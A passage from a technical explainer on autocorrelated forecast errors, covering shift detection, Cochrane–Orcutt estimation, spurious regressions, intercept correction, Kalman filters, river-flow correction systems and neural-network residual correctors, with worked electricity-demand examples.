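| Shift from 0 to 3, 20 days ago | Around 0 | Add 3, ignoring the older errors |
| Wandering error with φ = 0.9 | Long spells above and below 0 | Add 0.9 times the last error |

By the full formula for the variance of the mean, 20 wandering errors give only about as much information about the mean as 1.8 independent ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, their average is at least 3 away from zero in 42% of such records, although the process has no bias. Kirchner plots two series of 100 values from trendless noise with φ = 0.9. One looks like a decline followed by a climb, and the other like a sine wave.

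Formal tests for a shift have the same problem. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) describes the CUSUM test, which takes the sum of the first k errors and subtracts k/T times the sum of all T errors. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of this difference over all k, divided by σ√T. For independent errors in a long record, a value above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. With φ = 0.6, the standard deviation of the sums is twice as large, so at the same threshold the test would detect a shift in about three quarters of long records that contain none. Dividing by 2σ√T instead corrects for this, but the factor of 2 is estimated from the sample autocorrelation, which a real shift inflates, so the adjusted test is less sensitive.

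In a climate example from Grantham and colleagues, a straight line fitted to global temperatures rises by about 0.015°C a year before 2015 and 0.021°C a year after it, which looks like a surge in warming. Once the model allows for first-order autocorrelation of about 0.53, the evidence for a surge after 1974 is no longer significant. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable, though the long-term warming is not in doubt.

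Romano (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warns that standard algorithms for detecting mean shifts can find far too many, because they assume independent noise around a constant level between shifts. His alternative estimates the shifts, local fluctuations and autocorrelation together. Mean shifts can also be mistaken for autocorrelation. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts*, note that the Box–Pierce test assumes a stationary series, and propose a version that remains reliable when the mean shifts often.

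The forecaster can compare the explanations with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty of log T for each estimated number, where T is the number of errors. Lower values are better. In the earlier example of 100 errors whose level jumps from −5 to +5 halfway through, a model with one shift halves the variance, which lowers the BIC by 100 × log 2 = 69. The penalties for estimating the date and size of the shift add 4.6 each, leaving a net reduction of 60. A first-order autoregressive model with the sample autocorrelation of 0.49 lowers the BIC by only 23 after its penalty, so the shift is the better explanation. With a smaller shift or a shorter record, the two BIC values can be too close to favor either model. A known event on the right date, such as a new meter or a large customer leaving, is then better evidence than the BIC.

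### When a correction pays for its estimation

Adding b times the last error removes ρ²σ² from the MSE if b equals ρ, and a coefficient that misses ρ adds back (b − ρ)²σ². An estimate from T errors has a variance of about (1 − ρ²)/T, so estimation costs (1 − ρ²)σ²/T on average. The correction pays if

ρ² > (1 − ρ²)/T, which is the same as ρ² > 1/(T + 1)

or very nearly 1/T. With 100 errors the threshold for ρ is 0.1, half the usual significance band of 0.196. In the running example the correction gains 9 and its estimation costs 0.16, so the forecaster can be confident that it pays as long as the process stays the same.

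This is a special case of a rule for regressions. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, compare a model with two predictors to one that drops the second. Dropping it avoids the error from estimating one coefficient, about 1/T of the error variance, but moves the predictor's contribution into the errors. They find that the predictor is worth keeping if the expected value of its t-statistic (its noncentrality) exceeds about 1.

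The 1/T threshold applies to the true ρ, which the forecaster doesn't know. The square of the sample value, r², exceeds ρ² by about 1/T on average, so her best guess of ρ² is r² − 1/T. That is above 1/T only when r² is above 2/T. With 100 errors, this means r beyond ±0.14, which corresponds to a significance level of 16% instead of 5%. Castle and colleagues reach 16% by the same reasoning and note that it matches Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing models. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, suggests levels of 10% to 16% when the aim is to forecast.

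The table gives the approximate percentage reduction in MSE for three policies with 100 errors. A negative number means the policy makes forecasts worse.

| True ρ | Always correct | Correct if r is beyond ±0.14 | Correct if r is beyond ±0.196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

Correcting every time never loses more than 1%, and testing first helps only if the true autocorrelation is below about 0.1. These figures include the effect of estimates that pass a test usually being too large. Castle and colleagues' formula omits this effect because it averages the two models' errors according to how often each is chosen, so it overstates the benefit of testing. With 50 observations and a 5% test, they calculate that testing saves 1.8% when the variable is irrelevant, but the true saving is about 1.4%.

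*Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series* (Chan, Huang and Ing, 2013) proves that estimating parameters adds to the one-step MSE in proportion to their number, even for series whose autocorrelations fade very slowly. A correction using the last five errors would therefore add 0.80 to the MSE instead of 0.16, and the four extra terms would not improve the forecasts if the errors follow the first-order model.

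By the same rule, subtracting the estimated mean error lowers the expected MSE if the true bias is larger than the standard error of the mean, which is 1.0 here. The square of the estimated mean error, 2.25, overstates the squared bias by about 1.0, so her best guess of the squared bias is 1.25 and the expected gain is 0.25, or 1% of the MSE. Adding 0.6 times the last error would also remove 60% of any constant bias, so she has little reason to correct this one separately.

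The calculations assume that the future resembles the past. In the published version of their paper, Castle and colleagues find that the threshold of 1 still applies when the series has structural breaks, but that keeping an irrelevant predictor whose mean shifts can make forecasts worse.

### Finding the cause

A correction uses the correlation without explaining it. Knowing the cause often allows a larger improvement.

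| Cause | Sign in the errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | Positive, fading autocorrelation; a pattern when plotted against the variable | Add the variable |
| Missed season or lag | Spikes at multiples of the season, or at one short lag | Add seasonal terms or the missing lag |
| Random measurement error | Negative autocorrelation at lag 1 | Give the latest value less weight |
| Drifting instrument | Positive autocorrelation that a second instrument does not confirm | Recalibrate |
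| Structural break | A step in the plot; slowly declining autocorrelations | Add a step variable, or refit on later data |
| Unrelated trending series | High R² with a Durbin–Watson statistic near 0 | Model changes instead of levels |

Temperature is a likely omitted variable in electricity forecasts. Sun, Lang and Boning (2021), in *Adjusting for Autocorrelated Errors in Neural Networks for Time Series*, note that the public electricity datasets used to compare forecasting methods don't include it. If the forecaster's errors come entirely from the temperature effect, correcting with yesterday's error leaves an MSE of 16, while adding a weather forecast that accounts for 80% of the variance of the next day's effect would leave 5. If she cannot identify the missing variable, MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VI* gives the typical remedy, which is to add past values of the outcome as predictors.

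When a model misses a seasonal pattern, adding the pattern to the model also works much better than correcting the forecasts. In the earlier example of forecasts that run 12 too high every Sunday, adding 0.52 times the error from a week ago lowers the error variance from 33.6 to about 24, while adding a Sunday term to the model lowers it to 16. Kirchner models a smooth yearly cycle with one sine and one cosine term, which needs two coefficients instead of eleven monthly ones.

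When forecast errors are autocorrelated because of random measurement error, correcting the forecasts can do almost as well as fixing the model. Suppose the true level moves by independent steps of variance 1, the meter adds independent noise of variance 1, and each forecast repeats the last reading. The errors (actual minus forecast) have variance 3 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of −1/3. Subtracting a third of the last error from the next forecast lowers the error variance to 2.67. The best forecast, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.62 on the latest reading, lowers it to 2.62.

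A drifting instrument is harder to deal with. Sun and colleagues describe sensors in semiconductor factories whose noise changes more slowly than the sampling rate, so neighbouring errors contain similar noise. A correction would improve forecasts of the next reading by following the drift, but it would worsen forecasts of the true quantity. Separating the drift from the true quantity requires a second measurement or a recalibration.

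*Forecasting* (2020) attributes systematic forecast failure to two mistakes, unanticipated shifts in the mean and mismeasured starting values. Castle, Doornik and Hendry point out in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that the mean can shift even if the model's constant does not. If demand equals 40 plus 0.8 times the previous day's demand, it fluctuates around 40/(1 − 0.8) = 200. If the 0.8 falls to 0.75, demand settles around 160, and the old model's forecasts are then about 8 too high each day.

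### What correlated errors do to a regression

Least-squares estimates of regression coefficients are unbiased even when the errors are correlated with one another, provided the errors average zero whatever values the predictors take. Each estimate equals the true coefficient plus a weighted sum of the errors, and because the weights depend only on the predictors, that sum also averages zero. Forecasts from the regression are therefore unbiased, but they are inefficient because the forecaster ignores the predictable part of the next error and because other estimators would give less variable coefficient estimates.

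Least squares gives biased coefficients when the errors are autocorrelated and a predictor is a past value of the outcome. That past value contains past errors, which are correlated with the current one. For example, if the outcome is 0.5 times its last value plus an error with first-order autocorrelation of 0.6, least squares estimates the coefficient as about 0.85 instead of 0.5. Using 0.85 gives better forecasts from the last value alone, but it overstates the last value's direct effect on the next.

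The usual standard errors are wrong even when the coefficients are unbiased, because the formula assumes the errors are uncorrelated. If the predictor and the errors follow first-order autoregressive processes with coefficients a and φ, the variance of the estimated slope in a long record is (1 + aφ)/(1 − aφ) times what the usual formula gives. If both coefficients are 0.6, the factor is 2.1, so the standard error should be 46% larger. If the predictor has no autocorrelation, the factor is 1 and the usual formula is correct.

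A time trend has an autocorrelation a close to 1, so when the errors have autocorrelation φ = 0.6, the true standard error is about twice the reported one. Kirchner similarly found that it is more than twice as large for autocorrelations of about 0.6 and above. In his simulations with φ = 0.5 and 100 points, a 5% test found a trend in trendless data about 30% of the time, and a 0.1% test did so about 7% of the time. Collecting more data did not reduce these false positive rates.

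Correlated errors can make prediction intervals wider than necessary, as OTexts says, or too narrow, as Kirchner says, depending on the period the interval covers. For one day ahead, the forecaster's interval of ±9.8 contains 95% of outcomes, but ±7.8 would be enough after a correction. For the total error over a week, she would calculate a standard deviation of 5 × √7 = 13.2 if she assumed independence, but the true value is 22.8, so her 95% interval would contain only about 75% of outcomes.

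### Regressions between unrelated trends

The factor (1 + aφ)/(1 − aφ) grows without limit as both coefficients approach 1, and many economic series are close to random walks. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The ordinary 5% test was significant in about three quarters of 100 trials. The t-statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value instead of the expected 0.8, so the test would have needed a threshold of about 11 instead of 2. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test was significant in 96% of trials, and the regressions explained 59% of the variance on average.

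The warning sign is a low Durbin–Watson statistic, which averaged 0.32 with one predictor. Granger and Newbold conclude that an equation with strongly autocorrelated residuals is misspecified, however high its R². They recommend fitting the equation to the changes in each series as well as to the levels. In one of their examples, a regression of UK consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure from 1947 to 1962 has an adjusted R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59. When the regression is fitted to changes, the adjusted R² is −0.03 and the statistic is 2.21, so the apparent relationship disappears.

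Taking changes is not always right. When Granger and Newbold added white noise to the random walks, regressions on the changes had Durbin–Watson statistics of about 2.5, which means an autocorrelation of about −0.27, and the test found false relationships about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Two trending series can also be truly related, with a gap between them that always closes again, and using only the changes discards the information in that gap. Granger (2018) notes in *Spurious Regressions* that one solution in some cases is an error-correction model, which forecasts the change in one series partly from the current size of the gap.

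Correcting the errors in a second stage cannot fix a spurious regression. The errors behave like a random walk, so the forecaster would add nearly all of the last error. Her forecast then becomes the last actual value plus the slope times the latest change in the unrelated series, and the added term is only noise. If the slope is 0.5 and the two series change by similar amounts, the MSE is 25% higher than if she had repeated the last value.

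### Repairing the model or adding a second stage

If the forecaster can easily change the model, she should repair it first and then check whether the new errors are still correlated. She can also estimate the autocorrelation ρ and the regression coefficients together. In the Cochrane–Orcutt method, she subtracts ρ times the previous value from the outcome and from each predictor, fits the regression to the results, uses the new coefficients to re-estimate ρ, and repeats. A second stage keeps the original coefficients, so it is less accurate, but often only slightly. With 100 observations and one predictor whose own autocorrelation is 0.6, joint estimation would lower the MSE by only about 1% more than a second stage.

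Sun and colleagues estimated ρ jointly with the parameters of neural networks, because alternating between the two, as in Cochrane–Orcutt, did not train the networks successfully. They tested six types of network on 17 datasets, and adjusting for autocorrelation reduced the error in 98 of the 102 combinations. The average reduction was 32% for the LSTM, an older general-purpose design, but only 6% for a network designed for traffic forecasting. On one road-traffic dataset, switching from the LSTM to the traffic network reduced the error more than adjusting the LSTM did. The adjustment lowered the LSTM's relative error from 0.494 to 0.364, while the traffic network had 0.333 without any adjustment. Larger LSTMs also gained less from the adjustment than smaller ones.

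Their suggested thresholds for when to adjust are much too high. They propose 0.857, 0.928 and 0.984 as critical values for the errors' autocorrelation, but these are the values that 10%, 5% and 1% of their unadjusted networks exceeded. To show that errors are autocorrelated, they would have needed the values that white noise would exceed equally often. A forecaster who followed their thresholds would ignore an autocorrelation of 0.60, although correcting it removes 36% of the MSE.

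A second-stage correction is the natural choice when the forecaster can't change the model. If she buys her forecasts from a supplier, she may see only the numbers, but past forecasts and outcomes are enough to estimate a correction. A separate correction also suits physical models, such as those of weather or river flow, because it leaves their physics unchanged. If she instead tuned their parameters until the errors looked like white noise, the parameters might be compensating for a missing process, and the model could fail in conditions outside the record.

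Retraining a large model may take days, while a forecaster can re-estimate a correction's single coefficient every morning. Scarce recent data is another reason to prefer a correction. If conditions changed 20 days ago and the model has ten coefficients, estimating all ten from the 20 observations since then would add at least 50% of the unpredictable variance to the MSE, while estimating only the correction's coefficient would add about 5%. She could use the correction until she has enough data to refit the model.

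If a forecaster repairs the model after adding a correction, she has to re-estimate the correction or remove it, because the old correction would make the forecasts less accurate if their errors were already white noise.

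## Correcting forecasts with a mean shift or a linear error model

Suppose the electricity forecaster keeps her model unchanged and corrects its forecasts. The simplest correction adds the average of her past errors to each new forecast. Her errors persist from day to day, so she can do better with a model that predicts the next error from the last one.

### Adding an average error

If a forecaster's past errors average 1.5, she adds 1.5 to every forecast, so a base forecast of 200 becomes 201.5. This removes the bias, apart from the error in her estimate of it, but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged.

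If the bias drifts, she needs an average that favours recent errors. She could use the last 20 or 30 errors, or an exponentially weighted mean, which she updates each day:

new mean = (1 − w) × old mean + w × latest error

If the latest error gets a weight of w = 0.1, an old mean of 1.5 and a latest error of 5 give a new mean of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.85. The forecaster only has to store the current mean, not the past errors.

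Weather services use this method. Zhu and Cui (2013), in *Optimum Usage of Prior Forecast Information for Bias Correction*, report that a joint North American forecasting system puts a 2% weight on the latest error, and that the best weight depends on the horizon, variable, season and region. *Bias Correction For Global Ensemble Forecast* describes the same kind of correction for 35 variables in US and Canadian ensembles (sets of forecasts of the same weather).

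A larger weight follows changes faster but adds more noise. When the errors are white noise, the weighted mean has w/(2 − w) times their variance, and the correction adds all of this variance to the MSE. The table compares four weights.

| Weight w | Days to absorb half of a shift in bias | Change in MSE, white errors | Change in MSE, first-order errors with φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | +1% | −2% |
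| 0.1 | 7 | +5% | −8% |
| 0.3 | 2 | +18% | −19% |
| 0.65 | 1 | +48% | −25% |

In the running example, subtracting a weighted mean of past errors removes at most 25% of the MSE, whatever smoothing weight is used, while the best correction based on past errors removes 36%. The weights in the mean add up to 1, so it predicts that errors will stay at their recent level, but on average only 60% of the forecaster's error remains the next day.

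A longer record can still be better at long horizons. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) tried subtracting the average error over 25 years from forecasts of air pressure patterns for summer 2004. The corrected forecasts were less accurate than those using the 2% weight in the first week, but better in the second week on a measure of pattern accuracy. Errors two weeks ahead are larger and noisier, so estimating their bias probably takes more data.

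### A first-order error model

If the errors follow a first-order autoregressive model with mean m, the best correction for a forecast h steps ahead is

m + φʰ(e − m)

where e is the last error and φʰ is the autocorrelation at lag h.

Suppose the base forecast for each of the next three days is 100, the last error was +5, the mean error m is 0, and the autoregressive coefficient φ is 0.6. The corrections are 0.6 × 5 = 3, 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 and 0.216 × 5 = 1.08. If the uncorrected errors have a variance of 25, the variance left after correcting the forecast h days ahead is 25 × (1 − φ²ʰ), which gives standard deviations of 4, 4.66 and 4.88.

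| Days ahead | Correction | Corrected forecast | Error variance removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 103 | 36% | 95.2 to 110.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 101.8 | 13% | 92.7 to 110.9 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 101.08 | 5% | 91.5 to 110.6 |

With m = 1.5 instead, the corrections would be 3.6, 2.76 and 2.26, and they would approach 1.5 at longer horizons.

These percentages apply when the base forecast does not depend on recent demand, such as a regression on the calendar. Its error for Friday is then the same whether she makes the forecast on Monday or Thursday. If the model uses yesterday's demand, its errors differ by horizon, and she has to estimate a separate coefficient for each horizon from that horizon's error series.

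The uncorrected interval runs from 90.2 to 109.8 every day. It contains 95% of outcomes in the long run, but it contains 98.6% of the next day's outcomes after an error of 0 and only 83% after an error of 10. The corrected interval moves with the last error and contains 95% of outcomes in both cases, as long as φ is right. Her estimate of φ has a standard error of 0.08, which adds 0.08² times the square of the last error to the variance. The addition is a negligible 0.16 after an error of 5, but 1.4 after an error of 15.

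Some errors need a model with more than one lag. *Residual Diagnostic Plots for Checking for Model Mis-Specification in Time Series Regression* (Fraccaro, Hyndman and Veevers, 1998) fits a straight-line trend to the level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972. The deviations from the trend follow a second-order model with coefficients 0.98 and −0.28. If the lake is one foot above the trend this year and was on it last year, the model forecasts that it will be 0.98 feet above the trend next year. If it was two feet above last year, and so is already falling, the forecast is only 0.42 feet above.

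The same approach works for ensembles. *Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model* (2019) describes a method by Möller and Groß, who found strong autocorrelation in the errors of individual ensemble members. They fit a separate autoregressive model to each member's errors and use it to correct that member before combining the members into a probability distribution.

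### Carrying the whole last error forward

Intercept correction (b = 1) doubles the MSE if the errors are white noise and lowers it only if ρ is above 0.5. It is most useful after a level shift. Suppose the errors are white noise with variance 16, and their mean jumps from 0 to 10. The table gives the expected MSE on each day under four policies.

| Day | No correction | 0.6 × last error | Whole last error | Mean of last four errors |
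|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 16 | 21.8 | 32 | 20 |
| First day of the shift | 116 | 121.8 | 132 | 120 |
| Second | 116 | 37.8 | 32 | 76.3 |
| Third | 116 | 37.8 | 32 | 45 |
| Fourth | 116 | 37.8 | 32 | 26.3 |
| Fifth and later | 116 | 37.8 | 32 | 20 |

No correction helps on the first day, because no past error contains the shift. After that, correcting by the whole last error is more accurate than not correcting whenever the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise, which is 4 here. Correcting by the mean of the last four errors takes longer to adjust to the shift, but from the fourth day on it is more accurate than using the last error alone.

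Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, prove that adding the last error at every step gives unbiased forecasts if only the model's constant has shifted and the shift came before the forecast. But this doubles the error variance one step ahead and more than doubles it further ahead, because each step's forecast feeds into the next and the added error accumulates. If the model is a random walk, a forecast four steps ahead includes the last error four times, which raises its error variance from 4 times the shock variance to 4 + 16 = 20 times. Adding the average of the last four errors at each step instead would raise it to only 8 times.

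They tested this on a model of UK earnings, prices and unemployment, estimated on data up to 1979 and used to forecast up to early 1993. The model pulls earnings and prices back towards a long-run relationship that no longer held in the 1980s, so its earnings forecasts were too high. The table gives the root mean squared error for earnings in per cent, calculated from their reported biases and standard deviations, with the bias in brackets. The last column is for a model of the changes in the three series, which includes no long-run relationship.

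| Quarters ahead | No correction | Last error, at every step | Mean of last four errors, at every step | Model of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 (−0.9) | 1.2 (−0.1) | 1.1 (−0.2) | 1.3 (−0.4) |
| 4 | 5.2 (−3.6) | 4.5 (−0.9) | 3.2 (−1.3) | 3.2 (−1.9) |
| 8 | 8.1 (−6.8) | 8.8 (−2.5) | 5.7 (−3.0) | 5.2 (−4.6) |
| 12 | 9.6 (−8.9) | 12.6 (−3.2) | 9.0 (−4.1) | 7.5 (−7.0) |

Adding the last error reduced the bias at every horizon, but from eight quarters on the extra variance outweighed the gain. Adding the mean of four errors improved the forecasts at all four horizons. Correcting only the first step hardly changed the forecasts 12 quarters ahead, where the bias was still −8.7%. The model of changes fits the earlier data less well, but it was the most accurate for earnings at the two longest horizons because its forecasts do not return to the old relationship.

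After the break, a forecaster can also re-estimate the model on newer data or rewrite it in terms of changes. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, study both options, as well as intercept correction and estimating the break's future effect while the break is still under way.

### Estimating the model and its errors together

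If the forecaster can refit her model, she can use the method that Donald Cochrane and Guy Orcutt published in 1949. For a regression of demand y on temperature x, the full steps are:

1. Fit the regression by least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Estimate φ by regressing each residual on the one before it.
3. Subtract φ times the previous day's value from each day's demand and temperature. The constant column of ones becomes 1 − φ.
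4. Fit the regression again to these new columns.
5. Apply the new coefficients to the original data, compute new residuals, and return to step 2 until φ stops changing.

Suppose the coefficients settle at demand = 150 + 3 × temperature, with φ = 0.6. On Monday the temperature was 20 degrees and demand was 214, so the error was 4. On Tuesday the temperature was 22 degrees and demand was 221, so the error was 5. Tuesday's row in the new columns has demand 221 − 0.6 × 214 = 92.6, temperature 22 − 0.6 × 20 = 10 and constant 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The equation gives 150 × 0.4 + 3 × 10 = 90, and the remaining 2.6 is Tuesday's shock, 5 − 0.6 × 4. If Wednesday's temperature is 21 degrees, the regression gives 213 and the error correction adds 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the forecast is 216.

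Step 3 drops the first day because it has no predecessor. Prais and Winsten's 1954 version keeps that day and multiplies its row by √(1 − φ²), which is 0.8 for φ = 0.6, so that its error has the same variance as the shocks. At this φ, the first day contains as much information about the constant as four later rows, so keeping it adds 44% to the information in a 10-day record but only 4% in a 100-day record.

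The iterations can also converge to a poor value of φ. According to Sun and colleagues, the Hildreth–Lu method avoids this by trying a grid of values and choosing the best. They also describe the Beach–MacKinnon method, which maximises the exact likelihood, including the first observation, and keeps φ in the range where the errors are stationary.

Modern software usually fits a more general model, a regression with autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) errors. The error series may have several autoregressive and moving-average terms, and "integrated" means the model describes changes in the errors instead of their levels. The forecast is the regression's forecast plus a forecast of the error. If the errors are a random walk, the error forecast equals the last error, so intercept correction is a special case. Cebrián, Abaurrea and colleagues, in *Dynamic regression model for hourly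 river level forecasting under risk situations*, use a regression with autoregressive and moving-average errors to forecast the hourly level of the Ebro river in Spain about three days ahead. The model's coefficients switch between regimes because the time water takes to arrive from upstream varies.

These models have two kinds of residual that are easy to confuse. The difference between demand and the regression's prediction should be autocorrelated, because the model includes that autocorrelation. The difference between demand and the full forecast, which includes the error term, should be white noise. A forecaster who tests only the regression's residuals will find autocorrelation even when her model is correct. Fraccaro and colleagues recommend looking at several kinds of residual, because residuals from the full forecast are sensitive to mistakes in the regression.

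Estimating a base model and its error model together can make the base model less accurate. In *A strategy to overcome adverse effects of autoregressive updating of streamflow forecasts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2015) fitted a river-flow model jointly with each of three versions of a first-order error model in seven Australian and US catchments. With one version, the river model greatly overestimated the flow of the Orara River, and the error model had to correct this each day. Without the correction, the river model was less accurate than a constant forecast of the average flow. The correction fades at longer horizons, so those forecasts depend almost entirely on the river model. Fitting the river model first and the error model afterwards is simpler, but the first step treats the river model's errors as independent.

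### The equivalent model with lagged variables

A regression with first-order errors is also an ordinary regression on lagged variables. Replacing yesterday's error with yesterday's demand minus the regression's prediction gives

y(t) = a(1 − φ) + φy(t−1) + βx(t) − φβx(t−1) + u(t)

where a is the constant, β the effect of temperature and u the shock. In the temperature example, this is 60 + 0.6 × 221 + 3 × 21 − 1.8 × 22 = 216, the same forecast as before. Fraccaro and colleagues derive the general form for any number of lags.

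The error model requires the coefficient on yesterday's temperature in the lagged regression to equal −φβ, which econometricians call the common factor restriction. This restriction implies that a hot day raises demand on that day only. If buildings store heat, one extra degree today might raise demand by 3 today, 1.8 tomorrow and 1.08 the day after. The coefficient on yesterday's temperature would then be zero, so the error model would be wrong.

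To test the restriction, the forecaster fits the lagged regression twice, once with the coefficient tied to −φβ and once with it free. She then multiplies the number of observations by the log of the ratio of the sums of squared residuals, tied to free. If the restriction holds, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per restriction. With 100 observations and sums of 1,700 (tied) and 1,600 (free), the statistic is 100 × ln(1.0625) = 6.1. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value for one restriction, so she should use the free version.

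*Learning from limited temporal data* (2023), a study of how rainfall affects river flow, found in simulations that neither Cochrane–Orcutt nor Prais–Winsten estimated the effects better than its own method without a correction for autocorrelation. When the errors were autocorrelated, a regression on lagged variables did better, though it needed an extra step to recover the rainfall effects from its coefficients. The study also notes that error corrections assume the outcome does not influence the predictors. This assumption is safe for rivers, because flow does not cause rain, but it fails for a forecast of electricity demand that uses the market price as a predictor, because high demand raises the price.

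### Error feedback inside the model

Some models already contain error feedback. Exponential smoothing, for example, adds a fraction of the last error to the previous forecast to get the next one. A moving-average term is similar. If y(t) = μ + u(t) + θu(t−1), the forecast for tomorrow is μ plus θ times the last forecast error, and the forecast for every later day is μ. With θ = 0.5 and a last error of 5, the adjustments for the next three days are 2.5, 0 and 0, while the first-order model gives 3, 1.8 and 1.08. The last error is the error of the forecast with the feedback included, so the forecaster has to calculate the errors in order from the start of the record.

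The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, works out how much weight each error should get. Suppose the base forecast has a hidden bias that moves each day by a random step with variance Q, and each error equals the bias plus noise with variance R. The filter keeps an estimate of the bias and the variance P of that estimate. Each day the forecaster:

1. adds Q to P, because the bias may have moved
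2. computes the gain K = P/(P + R)
3. moves the estimate by K times the difference between the latest error and the estimate
4. multiplies P by 1 − K, because she now knows more

Suppose Q = R = 1 and P is 10 after the first step. The gain is 0.91 on the first day, 0.66 on the second and about 0.62 from the third day on. From then on the filter is an exponentially weighted mean with w = 0.62. If three days of data are missing, P grows and the next gain is 0.82, so the first new error gets more weight.

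A fixed weight assumes a particular ratio of the two variances. A steady gain of 0.02 requires Q/R = 0.0004, so the 2% weight in the weather system is best if the bias's typical daily change is about a fiftieth of the typical size of the noise.

The filter is also useful when the bias fades. Suppose the errors are the sum of a first-order process with φ = 0.9 and variance 9, and white noise with variance 16. Their lag-1 autocorrelation is only 0.32, but it declines slowly, to 0.29 at lag 2 and 0.26 at lag 3. Adding 0.32 times the last error to the next forecast removes 10% of the error variance. A Kalman filter that also multiplies its bias estimate by 0.9 each day removes 18%. The filter removes more because the last error alone is a noisy measure of the persistent part. In the running example, she needs only the last error.

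### River-flow forecasts in daily use

River forecasters have used first-order error corrections for decades. Their errors grow with the flow, so a correction that suits a flood may be far too large the next day. Some forecasters therefore apply the error model to transformed flows, such as logarithms. Suppose φ = 0.8, the last forecast was 100 and the actual flow was 120. If the river is rising and the next forecast is 300, a correction in the original units adds 16, while a correction in logarithms multiplies the forecast by 1.2^0.8 and adds 47, more than twice the last error. If the river is falling, the correction in the original units can be worse. After a forecast of 100 and an actual flow of 60, it subtracts 32 from a next forecast of 30 and gives a negative flow, while the correction in logarithms gives 20.

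Li and colleagues found both problems and proposed a restricted version, which uses the transformed correction but never changes the forecast by more than the last error. In the rising example, it would give 320. They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no more accurate than always predicting the average flow.

| River and conditions | Original units | Transformed | Restricted |
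|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie, falling | −0.41 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Tarwin, rising | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Guadalupe, rising | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The restricted version was not always the best, but it avoided the worst failures of the other two.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses a restricted correction of this kind in its public seven-day river forecasts, which it has issued as ensembles since December 2019. *Development of a national 7-day ensemble streamflow forecasting service for Australia* (Hapuarachchi, Bari and colleagues, 2022) tests the system on 100 catchments with forecasts for 2014 to 2016. The error model first corrects the bias and then applies the autoregressive update. The uncorrected and corrected forecasts used the same rainfall forecasts, so the differences between them come from the whole error model, not just the autoregressive step.

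The correction reduced the bias at every horizon. It also improved the forecasts' skill, which measures how much lower their error is than that of a seasonal benchmark, the typical flow for the time of year, but the improvement shrank with each day ahead. One day ahead, the corrected forecasts had less than half the benchmark's error in every catchment. They beat the benchmark in 80% of catchments six days ahead and in 60% seven days ahead. Most of the catchments where they did not have few gauges and rivers that run dry for part of the year. The correction deals only with errors in the river model, while errors in the rainfall forecasts grow with the horizon, so its benefit would shrink even if the river model's errors were very persistent.

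The benefit of correction shows a similar decline over 15 days in the European Flood Awareness System, which uses a Kalman filter to combine recent river observations with the ensemble forecast. *Evaluating the impact of post-processing medium-range ensemble streamflow forecasts* (Matthews, Barnard and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts with and without the correction at 522 stations. The median forecast improved at most stations at all horizons, but the gain fell sharply over the first seven days, and the share of stations where the correction made the forecast worse rose with the horizon. The largest improvements were in large, low-lying catchments that respond slowly to rain, where errors are likely to persist longest. At some stations, forecasts that had been too high became too low after the correction.

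## Correcting forecasts with machine-learned error models

A linear correction adds a fixed fraction of the last error to the next forecast. A machine-learned corrector instead computes the correction with a flexible function, usually a neural network. Training tunes the network's many adjustable numbers (weights) to reduce errors on past data. How to interpret a gain in accuracy depends on the corrector's inputs.

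An error-fed corrector predicts the next errors from the base model's past errors. It can help only if past errors contain information about later ones, so it exploits autocorrelation or a nonlinear version of it. A history-fed corrector predicts the errors from the same data the base model used, such as the last 96 values of the series. If it helps, the base model made poor use of its inputs, whether or not its errors are autocorrelated.

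Two earlier examples show how error-fed and history-fed correctors differ. If the electricity model had received the steelworks' nightly announcement but given it no weight, its errors would still be white noise. An error-fed corrector would then gain nothing, while a history-fed one could cut the MSE from 25 to 16. In the noisy-meter example, the forecaster makes the best possible use of yesterday's reading, so a corrector that receives only that reading gains nothing. One that receives the last error removes 1.2% of the variance, because that error depends on the reading from two days ago. An error-fed corrector therefore works partly by using older data than the base model does.

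### Neural networks on ARIMA residuals

The best-known early hybrid model comes from Zhang (2003), *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*. Zhang fits an ARIMA model, trains a small neural network to predict each residual from the few before it, and adds the two forecasts. A well-fitted ARIMA model leaves almost no autocorrelation in its residuals, so the network has to find nonlinear dependence, like that in the process with the term αu(t−1)u(t−2).

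Zhang tested one-step forecasts on three classic series: yearly sunspot numbers from 1700 to 1987, the logarithm of yearly counts of lynx trapped in Canada from 1821 to 1934, and the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar from 1980 to 1993. The table gives the MSE on the test data.

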